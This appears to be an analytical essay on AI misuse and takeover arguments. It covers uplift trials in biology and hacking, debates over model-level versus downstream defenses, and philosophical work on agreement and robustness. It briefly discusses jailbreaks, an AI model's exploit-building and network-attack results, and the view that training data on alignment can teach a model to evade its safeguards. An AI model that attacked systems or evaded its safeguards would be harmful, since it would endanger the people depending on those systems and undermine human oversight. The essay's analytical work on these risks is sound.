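In the same study, Zhang and colleagues measured uplift by giving 57 novices questions from eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use several AI models. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

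The comparison with experts is loose, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers also didn't assign everyone at random, because the ten participants from outside science and engineering alternated between working with and without AI. Still, a fourfold difference is hard to attribute to these flaws. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

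An attacker would also have to do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI models help novices with such work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a stocked laboratory on five tasks that model the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions.

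Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these success rates before the results were in:

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
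| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off.

AI may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hurt slightly or helped considerably, but a fourfold gain like the one on the computer looks unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the course of the trial, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, and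 people with AI grew less impressed with it.

Other studies fit this pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials since 2023 (CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Two earlier laboratory trials, with 8 and 10 participants, found either no uplift or a trend too weak to confirm. A controlled trial of two of Anthropic's 2025 models found that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work.

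### Is knowledge the obstacle?

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If attackers are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, a chatbot that knows more biology won't help them much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that Kapoor co-wrote, had already argued that access to information is only one of the steps leading to an attack. It found no good model at the time of how better information would raise the risk across all of those steps.

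But the novices in Active Site's trial were also getting bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task began with planning done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people who got the key part of the planning right, and only 12 of them finished the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had ended up with a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate in the hands-on stage was about 41%, rather than 21%. The people with faulty plans might have failed at the bench even with workable ones, so 41% could be too high.

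Each side can use this reanalysis. It confirms that mid-2025 models gave less help than their test scores suggested, because they often made mistakes at a point where mistakes had serious consequences. But it also suggests that the novices lacked knowledge as well as skill, and a more accurate model could supply that knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. The forecasters had expected less change. After learning the 2025 result, they gave a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

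Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that critics confuse expert judgment, which takes years to acquire, with basic techniques, which thousands of students learn every year in days or weeks. But those students usually have teachers. Active Site's novices had none, and about 94% of them had not finished the core tasks after eight weeks. Lack of skill was evidently an obstacle for most of them, even if bad advice made it look larger than it was.

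Written tests are becoming a poor substitute for such trials. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests no longer give useful information about what newer models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real-world risk.

### What experts expect from uplift and safeguards

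Nobody can test by experiment how many people would attempt an attack or how well defenses would hold up, so the best available evidence for those premises is expert judgment. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

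The median expert put it at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% in another scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Adding safeguards to the second scenario lowered the estimate to 0.4%, which is about nine-tenths of the way back to 0.3%.

Those safeguards included requiring AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The drop to 0.4% therefore doesn't show how well safeguards would work if equally capable open-weight models were already in circulation.

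The predicted increase may also be too large. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own conditional forecasts, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters later that year about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The two surveys used different groups and slightly different definitions, so their results aren't necessarily inconsistent. But the experts in the first survey may have given too much weight to a test score.

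The trial of novices had a modest effect on the later group's estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of people without it did, they gave a median estimate of only 0.7%. Presumably they thought that most would-be attackers would still lack something else, or that defenses would stop them.

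Scientists disagree about those defenses. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. Gounder sees gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in US federal rules on risky research.

### Hacking, where the capability is visible

Laboratory skill isn't an issue in hacking, because a model can do much of the work itself. Researchers can also quickly check whether an attack works by running it against a test system.

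In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, saying that it was far better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first. Some skeptics suspected that the claim about hacking was marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished between two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and building an exploit to take advantage of it.

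The evidence for a jump in building exploits was strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it even once.

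The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations may have been searching harder. In curl, which is heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

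At least one prominent AGI skeptic took this evidence seriously. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus called the question of whether Mythos is AGI a red herring and wrote that AI "doesn’t need to be AGI to cause harm".

An argument about hacking still needs the premise about mass harm, which is harder to establish for hacking than for a pandemic. Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which was about as good as an early version of Mythos Preview, without any catastrophe. Defenders can use these models too, and in Project Glasswing they got to use one first. Epoch AI thought that wide access would probably force defenders to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks. Such a rise would be serious but might still fall short of mass harm.

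A sound misuse argument has to show that AI helps attackers in the same field where they could cause mass harm. Advocates sometimes list biology and hacking together, which can hide a gap in the argument, because the potential for mass harm is clearest in biology while AI's help to attackers is clearest in hacking.

### Should the defense be in the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the last premise, that the proposed measure would help. An attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent, so their Knight First Amendment Institute essay places the main defenses downstream of the model, where attackers try to do damage. For fraudulent emails, these defenses are filters, secure browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders and acting when people try to buy materials. They add that limits on models would deprive defenders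 of useful tools, while determined attackers could train their own models.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* defends resilience, an approach that spreads defenses across society. It calls nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands, brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It also warns that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

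A person could accept the first six premises and still conclude that governments should make DNA sellers screen their orders, which would regulate the DNA trade rather than AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a good reply. They concede that training a model to refuse harmful requests can slow down casual attackers, and the novices in the misuse argument are mostly casual attackers. Email fraud is also an unusually favorable example for them, because almost any persuasive email could be innocent, while few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a pandemic virus. But some researchers have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a strict model will sometimes refuse them.

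Downstream defenses also take time to build, and limits on a model can provide that time. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that Anthropic's restricted release let defenders find and strengthen exposed systems before the model's abilities became widely available. SecureBio also says this succeeded only because one company chose to act responsibly, which is a reason to want rules.

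Many proposals combine both kinds of defense. The forecasters assumed both protected models and DNA screening when they estimated 0.4%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers both technical safeguards and measures for the rest of society. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in sharing responsibility for defense with others, and it helped fund Active Site's trial.

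Open-weight models are the hardest case for the reply, because restricting a new model achieves little if people can already download one that is just as helpful. The AI developer Reflection examined this question before releasing its model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, half using Beam and half using an existing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. Twenty people are too few to show that the models are equally safe, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. But comparison with an existing model is the relevant one for a decision about a new model, whereas most uplift trials compare AI with the internet alone.

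### Fewer premises, or easier ones to test?

When written out in full, the misuse argument has seven premises, as many as the takeover argument. Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument has six, but those support only a forecast of catastrophe. To support a policy, the argument needs a seventh premise, that some measure would lower the risk.

The misuse argument has an advantage in that people can test several of its premises now. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, including preparation. Carlsmith's premises cover the period to 2070 and mostly concern systems that didn't exist when he wrote. After Parry and colleagues' forecasters had seen the trial's result and one another's predictions, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak varied notably less. Some of that agreement may have come from reading each other's answers, but they could also all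 reason from the trial's result. Skeptics can say in advance how much uplift would change their minds, and then wait for a trial's result.

A premise that is easy to test can still be false. The best laboratory evidence on mid-2025 models comes from a trial that gives skeptics a fair reason to doubt that novices got much uplift in biology. Test results also go out of date quickly. One of the trial's authors notes in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running.

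Because safeguards can take months to develop, he argues that companies should build them before a trial shows that they are urgently needed. That is sensible if the safeguards are cheap and the possible harm is large. But he is asking skeptics to support precautions before anyone has established the uplift, and many of them object to the same kind of request when the danger is an AI takeover.

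## Agreement without shared reasons, and when it counts as evidence

Someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy can both want DNA sellers to screen their orders. The first may worry that a rogue AI will order the parts of a virus, and the second that a terrorist will do so without any help from AI. They can ask a legislator for the same law without first agreeing about AGI.

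The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) named this arrangement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. In an incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on a decision but not on the theory behind it. One of his examples is legal protection for endangered species. Some people support it because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because they hope an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. A judge does not have to decide which of these reasons is right to enforce the law against a dam that would wipe out a species of fish.

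Sunstein thinks judges often work this way. They agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Two judges may disagree about whether free speech matters because it serves democracy or because it respects the individual, and still agree that the police can't arrest a man for criticizing the mayor.

Sunstein values this habit for several reasons. Courts have to decide cases on time, and few judges are philosophers. Judges also don't have to tell the losing side that its deepest beliefs are false, which he sees as a form of mutual respect. And the law can change more easily as people's moral views change if courts haven't already committed themselves to a complete theory.

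Sunstein treats this as a presumption with exceptions. Judges sometimes need a broader theory, for instance when their narrow decisions start to contradict one another. People can also agree for different reasons and all be wrong. In 1873, eight of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that Illinois could refuse to let Myra Bradwell practice law because she was a woman. Some reasoned from the limits of federal power, and others from what they saw as the proper destiny of women.

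People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, says that constitution writers need this kind of agreement, on phrases such as "freedom of speech", while people who live under constitutions need agreement on particular practices. In AI policy, "AI should be safe" is such an abstraction, and a rule about DNA orders is a particular practice.

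The philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and moral philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons from their own beliefs. A Catholic and an atheist may both hold that the state must not punish heresy, the Catholic because she believes nobody can force faith and the atheist because he believes there is no such thing as heresy. Rawls contrasted this with a truce. In the 16th century, he thought, Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only while neither could win, since both believed that a ruler should enforce the true religion.

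Rawls expected people in deep conflict to look for common ground at a more abstract level, whereas Sunstein's judges look for it in the details. Rawls also distinguished a truce from an agreement that each side supports for its own moral reasons, and this distinction is useful for AI policy. A company that accepts outside testing only to head off a stricter law has made a truce, and it will probably lobby against the tests once the stricter law is no longer a threat.

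### A proposal for AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed using Sunstein's idea to unite two groups of AI policy researchers, one working on existing problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other on what much more capable systems might do later. They called the split "fuzzy" and thought people exaggerated it, but they worried that a divided field would compete for policymakers' attention and end up looking like interest groups.

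They traced the split to several disagreements. Researchers differ in how much uncertainty they will tolerate before they act. Some see the failures of present systems as small-scale versions of future ones, and others reject the comparison. Researchers also disagree about whether rules written now can still matter when the technology has changed.

Stix and Maas supported their case for unity with historical examples. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and technical and social scientists who opposed missile defenses helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But the nanotechnology field split publicly in 2003 and, they think, missed a chance to influence policy. These three selected cases illustrate the idea but can't show that unity made the difference. Stix and Maas also mention that scientists who wanted international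 control of nuclear weapons in the 1940s failed.

"Bridging the Gap: The Case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI Policy" sets two conditions for such an agreement. The underlying disagreement has to seem intractable, at least in the time available, and both sides have to want to address an urgent practical problem. The paper's candidates for agreement include norms for publishing AI research that criminals could misuse, rules for military AI, defenses against disinformation, and limits on hidden manipulation of citizens. On publishing norms, some researchers would be worried about fraud and misinformation, and others about the long-term danger of developing advanced AI in the open.

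Stix and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks. An agreement of this kind can be brittle, because its limits are undefined and the partners may suddenly find that they want different things. It is a stopgap, and it may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The partners may also settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas call that outcome the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their principles and still get no policy. They propose tying every agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme that names the safety tests.

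They also admit that their conditions assume that AI policy is urgent and that the disagreement won't soon resolve itself, and that some people dispute both assumptions. The second looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Sunstein's judges can expect to disagree about the basis of free speech for the rest of their lives, but much of the disagreement about AGI is about what will happen. Caleb Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin to improve itself in a continuing loop within 12 to 24 months. If it does, or clearly fails to, people who had agreed on a policy despite different forecasts will have to decide whether they still want it.

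### One shared argument or several separate ones

When people with very different views support the same policy, they may all have accepted one argument whose premises are weak enough for everyone to accept, or each may have a separate argument for it. The Transformer article sought a shared argument and asked AGI skeptics to accept the same case about bioweapons and hacking that worries everyone else. Stix and Maas had separate arguments in mind.

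A list of supporters doesn't show whether they share one reason or have several, but this affects how much support a policy keeps when one reason turns out to be wrong. Suppose everyone wants outside testing of AI models solely because they think AI could help attackers. If good trials then show that it gives attackers no extra help, everyone loses their reason at once. If some supporters want testing to protect consumers and others want it to catch signs of a takeover, the policy keeps much of its support after the same result.

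*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), by the philosopher William Wimsatt, opens with a comparison by Charles Sanders Peirce that fits this difference. Peirce wanted philosophers to reason less like a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link, and more like a cable, whose many fibers can each be slender. Shortening an argument removes links from the chain, while adding a separate argument for the same conclusion adds a fiber to the cable.

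If three independent arguments for testing each have a 50% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 88%. A single argument with a 50% chance of being sound stays at 50% however many people accept it. But separate arguments can share a premise. All three arguments for testing depend on testers being able to find the dangers they are looking for, so if testers can't, all three fail.

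The people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development had a range of worries, so their agreement rested more on separate reasons than on a shared one. Asking a proposal's supporters what would change their minds can show which kind of agreement they have.

### When agreement among models is evidence

Biologists face a similar problem, because they often have several models of the same thing and know that all are partly wrong. Levins (1966) explained why they can't avoid this in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. A faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, and then they can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or the simplifications.

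Levins's solution was to build several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give a similar result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call a conclusion robust if it still follows when the assumptions behind it change.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example about pesticides. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average numbers of each give this ratio:

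predators per prey = rb/m

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn the prey they catch into young. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. Both changes reduce the ratio, so the prey become more numerous relative to the predators. A farmer who sprays an orchard can therefore end up with more pests for each insect that eats them.

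The simplest model lets the prey multiply without limit if nothing eats them, which is plainly false. If we add a maximum population K that the land can support, and write a for the rate at which predators catch prey, the ratio becomes:

predators per prey = rb/m − r/(aK)

Spraying still lowers the ratio as long as the predators can survive at all, even in a model where they can only eat so much. The result about pesticides is therefore robust. The simplest model also predicts that the two populations will rise and fall forever in a regular cycle, but even a slight limit on the prey makes that cycle disappear, so it was a product of the simplification.

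Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that this procedure can't confirm anything, because it uses only models and no data. If we know that at least one model is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if all the models are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't guarantee that the result is true. The models may also agree because they share a feature that has no counterpart in nature.

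Wimsatt discusses a case in biology where modelers seemed to confirm one another's work but were repeating the same mistake. In a series of mathematical models, group selection, the process in which evolution favors some groups of animals over others, was too weak to matter much. The biologist Michael Wade then showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak, and he found large effects in experiments with flour beetles.

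Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never meant to do without data. Biologists use observation to choose the central assumption and to test its consequences. Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models, but he thinks robustness analysis supports a conditional claim. If predator numbers depend mostly on how fast the prey grow, and prey numbers mostly on how fast the predators die, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favor the prey. Someone still has to observe a particular orchard to find out whether it meets that condition.

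Philosophers still disagree about how far agreement among models counts as evidence. Dethier argues that agreement among suitably varied models confirms a hypothesis just as agreement among varied experiments does. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sees limits to treating agreement among models as a kind of explanatory reasoning. Both can accept that agreement is weaker evidence when the models share errors.

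### From models to worldviews

A worldview about AI is a little like one of Levins's models. It simplifies, it is probably wrong somewhere, and people use it to predict what a policy will do. If people with opposed worldviews all predict that a measure will help, the prediction doesn't depend on the points where they disagree, though it may still depend on a mistake they all share.

Policy does have one advantage over biology here. Orzack and Sober's easy case, where at least one model is true, can arise simply because the alternatives cover every possibility. AI will either transform the world suddenly or it won't. So the chance that a measure does good is:

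P(good) = P(sudden) × P(good given sudden) + P(not sudden) × P(good given not sudden)

If a measure has an 80% chance of doing good whether or not a sudden transformation happens, its overall chance is 80%, however likely we think the transformation is. We don't have to settle the argument about AGI or need the people who disagree to be independent of one another. If the measure has a 90% chance of doing good in a sudden transformation and a 20% chance otherwise, its overall chance could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how likely the transformation is, so the argument about AGI matters a great deal.

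This reasoning is only as reliable as the two conditional estimates. Real worldviews also contain far more than a prediction about speed, so two of them seldom cover every possibility. For example, AI might transform the world suddenly but remain under one government's control. A policy that both the takeover argument's proponents and the skeptics had recommended might then do no good.

### What a signature is worth

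An outsider who can't judge the arguments may treat agreement as testimony. In the earlier example of the broken smoke alarm, thirty neighbors' signatures were good evidence only if the neighbors had tested the alarm. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, to calculate how strong such evidence is.

Suppose we start with even odds that a statement is true, and one person signs it. We multiply the odds by this ratio:

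(chance of signing if the statement is true) ÷ (chance of signing if it is false)

If 90% of the people asked would sign a true statement and 80% would sign it even if it were false, the ratio is 9 to 8, and the statement's probability rises from 50% to about 53%. If 40% would sign a true statement and only 10% a false one, the ratio is 4 to 1, and the probability rises to 80%. A refusal counts as well:

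| Kind of statement | Would sign if true | Would sign if false | Probability after a signature | Probability after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to sign | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Hard to sign | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

A signature on the easy statement, which more people would sign, is weaker evidence than a signature on the hard one. It takes twelve independent signatures on the easy statement to match one on the hard statement. But a refusal to sign the easy statement is quite informative, because nearly everyone signs it.

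Organizers usually publish the names of the people who signed a statement and leave out those who declined. Suppose they ask 100 people to sign an easy statement, and each person independently has a 90% chance of signing if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. If we start from even odds, 80 signatures make the odds about 85 to 1 that the statement is false, while 90 make them about 39 to 1 that it is true. A reader who sees only a list of names can't tell which case applies, because the list omits how many people were asked and nobody knows the exact signing rates for a real statement.

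Signatures are also weaker evidence when people copy one another. If thirty researchers sign because a famous colleague did, and would have done so whether or not the statement was true, their signatures add nothing to the first one. The most informative signer is someone we wouldn't expect to sign if the statement were false. A company that sells DNA screening software would sign a call for more DNA screening whether or not more was needed. A well-known AGI skeptic's signature on a warning about AI takeover would be much stronger evidence, though still one person's judgment.

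People who draft a statement for wide support tend to make its signatures less informative about whether its central worry is correct. They remove the words that doubters object to, so a larger share of people would sign even if the worry were mistaken. They may have good reasons, since a legislator who needs votes wants to know how many people will back a proposal, and a long list of names from different camps shows this. But the list can measure support accurately and still provide almost no evidence about whether the worry is justified.

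A signature is also evidence only for the statement it endorses. If an AGI skeptic signs a call for DNA screening, that signature does not support the takeover argument, even if most of the other signers believe it.

### More probable because it rules out less

The drafters' method also makes claims less informative. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, pointed out that claiming less can make a claim more probable, as the conjunction rule implies. He measured a claim's content by how much it rules out, so the more content a claim has, the less probable it is. He concluded that scientists who wanted only probable claims would end up with trivial ones. For example, a forecast that it will rain someday is almost certainly right, but nobody can use it to plan a picnic.

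"AI could cause serious harm" is very likely true, but it rules out almost no policies. A legislator has more to act on in the claim that "AI will soon help novices make a pandemic virus, and companies can prevent this by limiting access", though that claim is more likely to be false.

The same trade applies to whole arguments. The conclusion of a valid argument can't contain more information than its premises do. The misuse argument has no premise about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, so it can't by itself support a measure whose only purpose is to deal with such systems. A comparison of some common proposals shows the cost:

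| Measure | Does the misuse argument support it? | Does the takeover argument support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | A little, as a barrier to one route |
| Limiting who can use dangerous models | Yes | Partly, but the developer's own use remains |
| Protecting models from theft | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Yes, for abilities that help attackers | Yes, and for signs of unwanted goals |
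| Alignment research | Only to make models refuse harmful requests | Yes |
| Slower development | Only if narrower measures fail | Yes |

The gap is clearest in alignment research. A system that does exactly what its user wants would be aligned by one common definition, but it would also help a terrorist. The misuse argument gives developers a reason to train models to refuse some orders, but not to find out whether a model has concealed aims that no user asked for.

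On slower development, the misuse argument is about who gets access. A company that trains an extremely capable model and gives no outsider access to it has addressed the main concern about misuse, provided that its staff are trustworthy and nobody steals the model. Someone who accepts the takeover argument may think the danger begins then, because the company will use the model for its own research.

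The misuse argument can support slower development only if an advocate adds that other developers will soon publish an equally capable open-weight model, that downstream defenses won't be ready in time, and that a slowdown is feasible and would help defenders more than attackers. Each of these claims is disputable, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute some of them, so the extended argument no longer assumes very little.

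People who fear an AI takeover therefore face a tactical choice when they join a coalition against misuse. A law about biological weapons may create an agency with expert staff and legal powers that Congress can later extend. But legislators may instead decide that they have dealt with AI. We can't tell from the structure of the arguments which is more likely.

### When one side's remedy is the other side's risk

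In the agreements discussed so far, the parties wanted different amounts of the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discuss a harder case, where a policy that reduces the risk one side fears increases the risk the other side fears. They think this makes some compromises between the two views of AI worse than they look.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a policy conflict is nonproliferation, which would keep advanced AI in the hands of a few closely watched organizations. This makes sense if superintelligence is the danger, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates wealth and power in those organizations and takes useful tools away from defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a normal technology in a capitalist society to cause harms like those of earlier technologies, including inequality, and they think drastic controls would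 make such harms much worse. They would promote open models to spread power and strengthen defenses, but someone who fears superintelligence would see each open model as a system that nobody can recall.

Splitting the difference may satisfy neither side. Suppose a government licenses ten companies to build advanced AI. Someone who thinks a single mistake could be fatal will say ten is far too many, while someone who fears monopoly will say it is far too few. The compromise could leave the world with both a concentrated industry and a takeover.

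The objection is strongest against rules that decide who may build or use AI. It is weaker against a duty to protect models from theft, which places little burden on small companies and helps under both views. It is also weaker against a six-month limit on a handful of models, which would concentrate power much less than a permanent licensing system and which legislators could let lapse.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right rather than wait until one side wins, and they look for measures that help whichever view is correct. Their examples include early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and support for defenders who want to use AI. They list separately the measures they expect to help only if AI is a normal technology, such as releasing open models and having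 several regulators compete. Without that separation, advocates of resilience could present their whole program as neutral.

Watney starts from a different expectation and arrives at a similar list. He takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously and thinks the evidence now counts against doubts about AI's capabilities. He leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, the foundation where Carlsmith wrote his report, then called Open Philanthropy. Watney leaves conflicts over values to democratic politics, but he thinks policymakers can hedge when people disagree about which AI future is coming. He sees essentially no downside in fully funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, at about $84 million a year. He also wants independent auditors and an agency that would investigate AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates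 plane crashes.

He adds a reason to be careful about locking in technical rules now. Two or three years ago, he writes, people in AI safety agreed that developers should include alignment research in a model's training data, so that the model would understand what they wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can teach a model how to evade its safeguards. Many experts would have sincerely endorsed the earlier advice, which now appears to have been mistaken.

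The overlap between these proposals is better evidence than agreement between two people who already shared a forecast. But Orzack and Sober's objection still applies, because Watney, like Narayanan and Kapoor, assumes that governments can build competent institutions and that those institutions will notice danger in time to act. A libertarian who doubts government competence, or a pessimist who expects no warning, has no reason to be persuaded by how many people agree on the rest.

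A measure can also help under both views but be far too weak under one. If Soares is right that the chance of ruin is above 90%, a good system for reporting incidents might lower it slightly. He could support the system and still regard the agreement as a distraction from what he thinks humanity needs to do.

Measurement is easy to agree on partly because each side expects the results to prove it right. Skeptics who expect no sudden jump in AI's abilities lose little by funding a search for one. Forecasters who expect very different futures have agreed on enough to write a joint essay. Agreement becomes harder to maintain when a result arrives and somebody has to act on it.

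The parties can deal with part of that problem in advance by agreeing on a conditional rule, much like Weisberg's claim about pesticides. For example, they might agree that if a trial finds a new model triples novices' success at reconstructing a virus, its developer must delay the release until better safeguards are ready. A skeptic can sign because he thinks the condition won't be met, and someone more worried can sign because she thinks it will. Such a rule is more specific than a call for responsible AI because it sets a trigger and a consequence. The signers don't need to agree about AGI, but they must agree beforehand on what counts as a fair trial. The dispute over Active Site's results suggests that this would take some work.

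## Experiments on which arguments move people

The arithmetic that favors short arguments assumes that people accept a conclusion only if they accept its premises. In experiments, people often respond instead to how coherent a story is, and an extra assumption can make a story more coherent but less likely to be true.

### Long stories

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts. Some of them estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, the longer scenario can't be the more probable one. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension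 alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating.)

No forecaster contradicted herself, because nobody saw both versions. The invasion seems to have supplied a reason for the break that people who considered the break alone hadn't thought of. Students made a similar error about disasters. They put the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 3.1%, but the chance of a flood that deadly anywhere in North America at only 2.2%.

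People also make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, when they see both options together. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. They then gave 58 other students two arguments. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "bank teller" must be more likely. The other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument is invalid, but it convinced 65% of them. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

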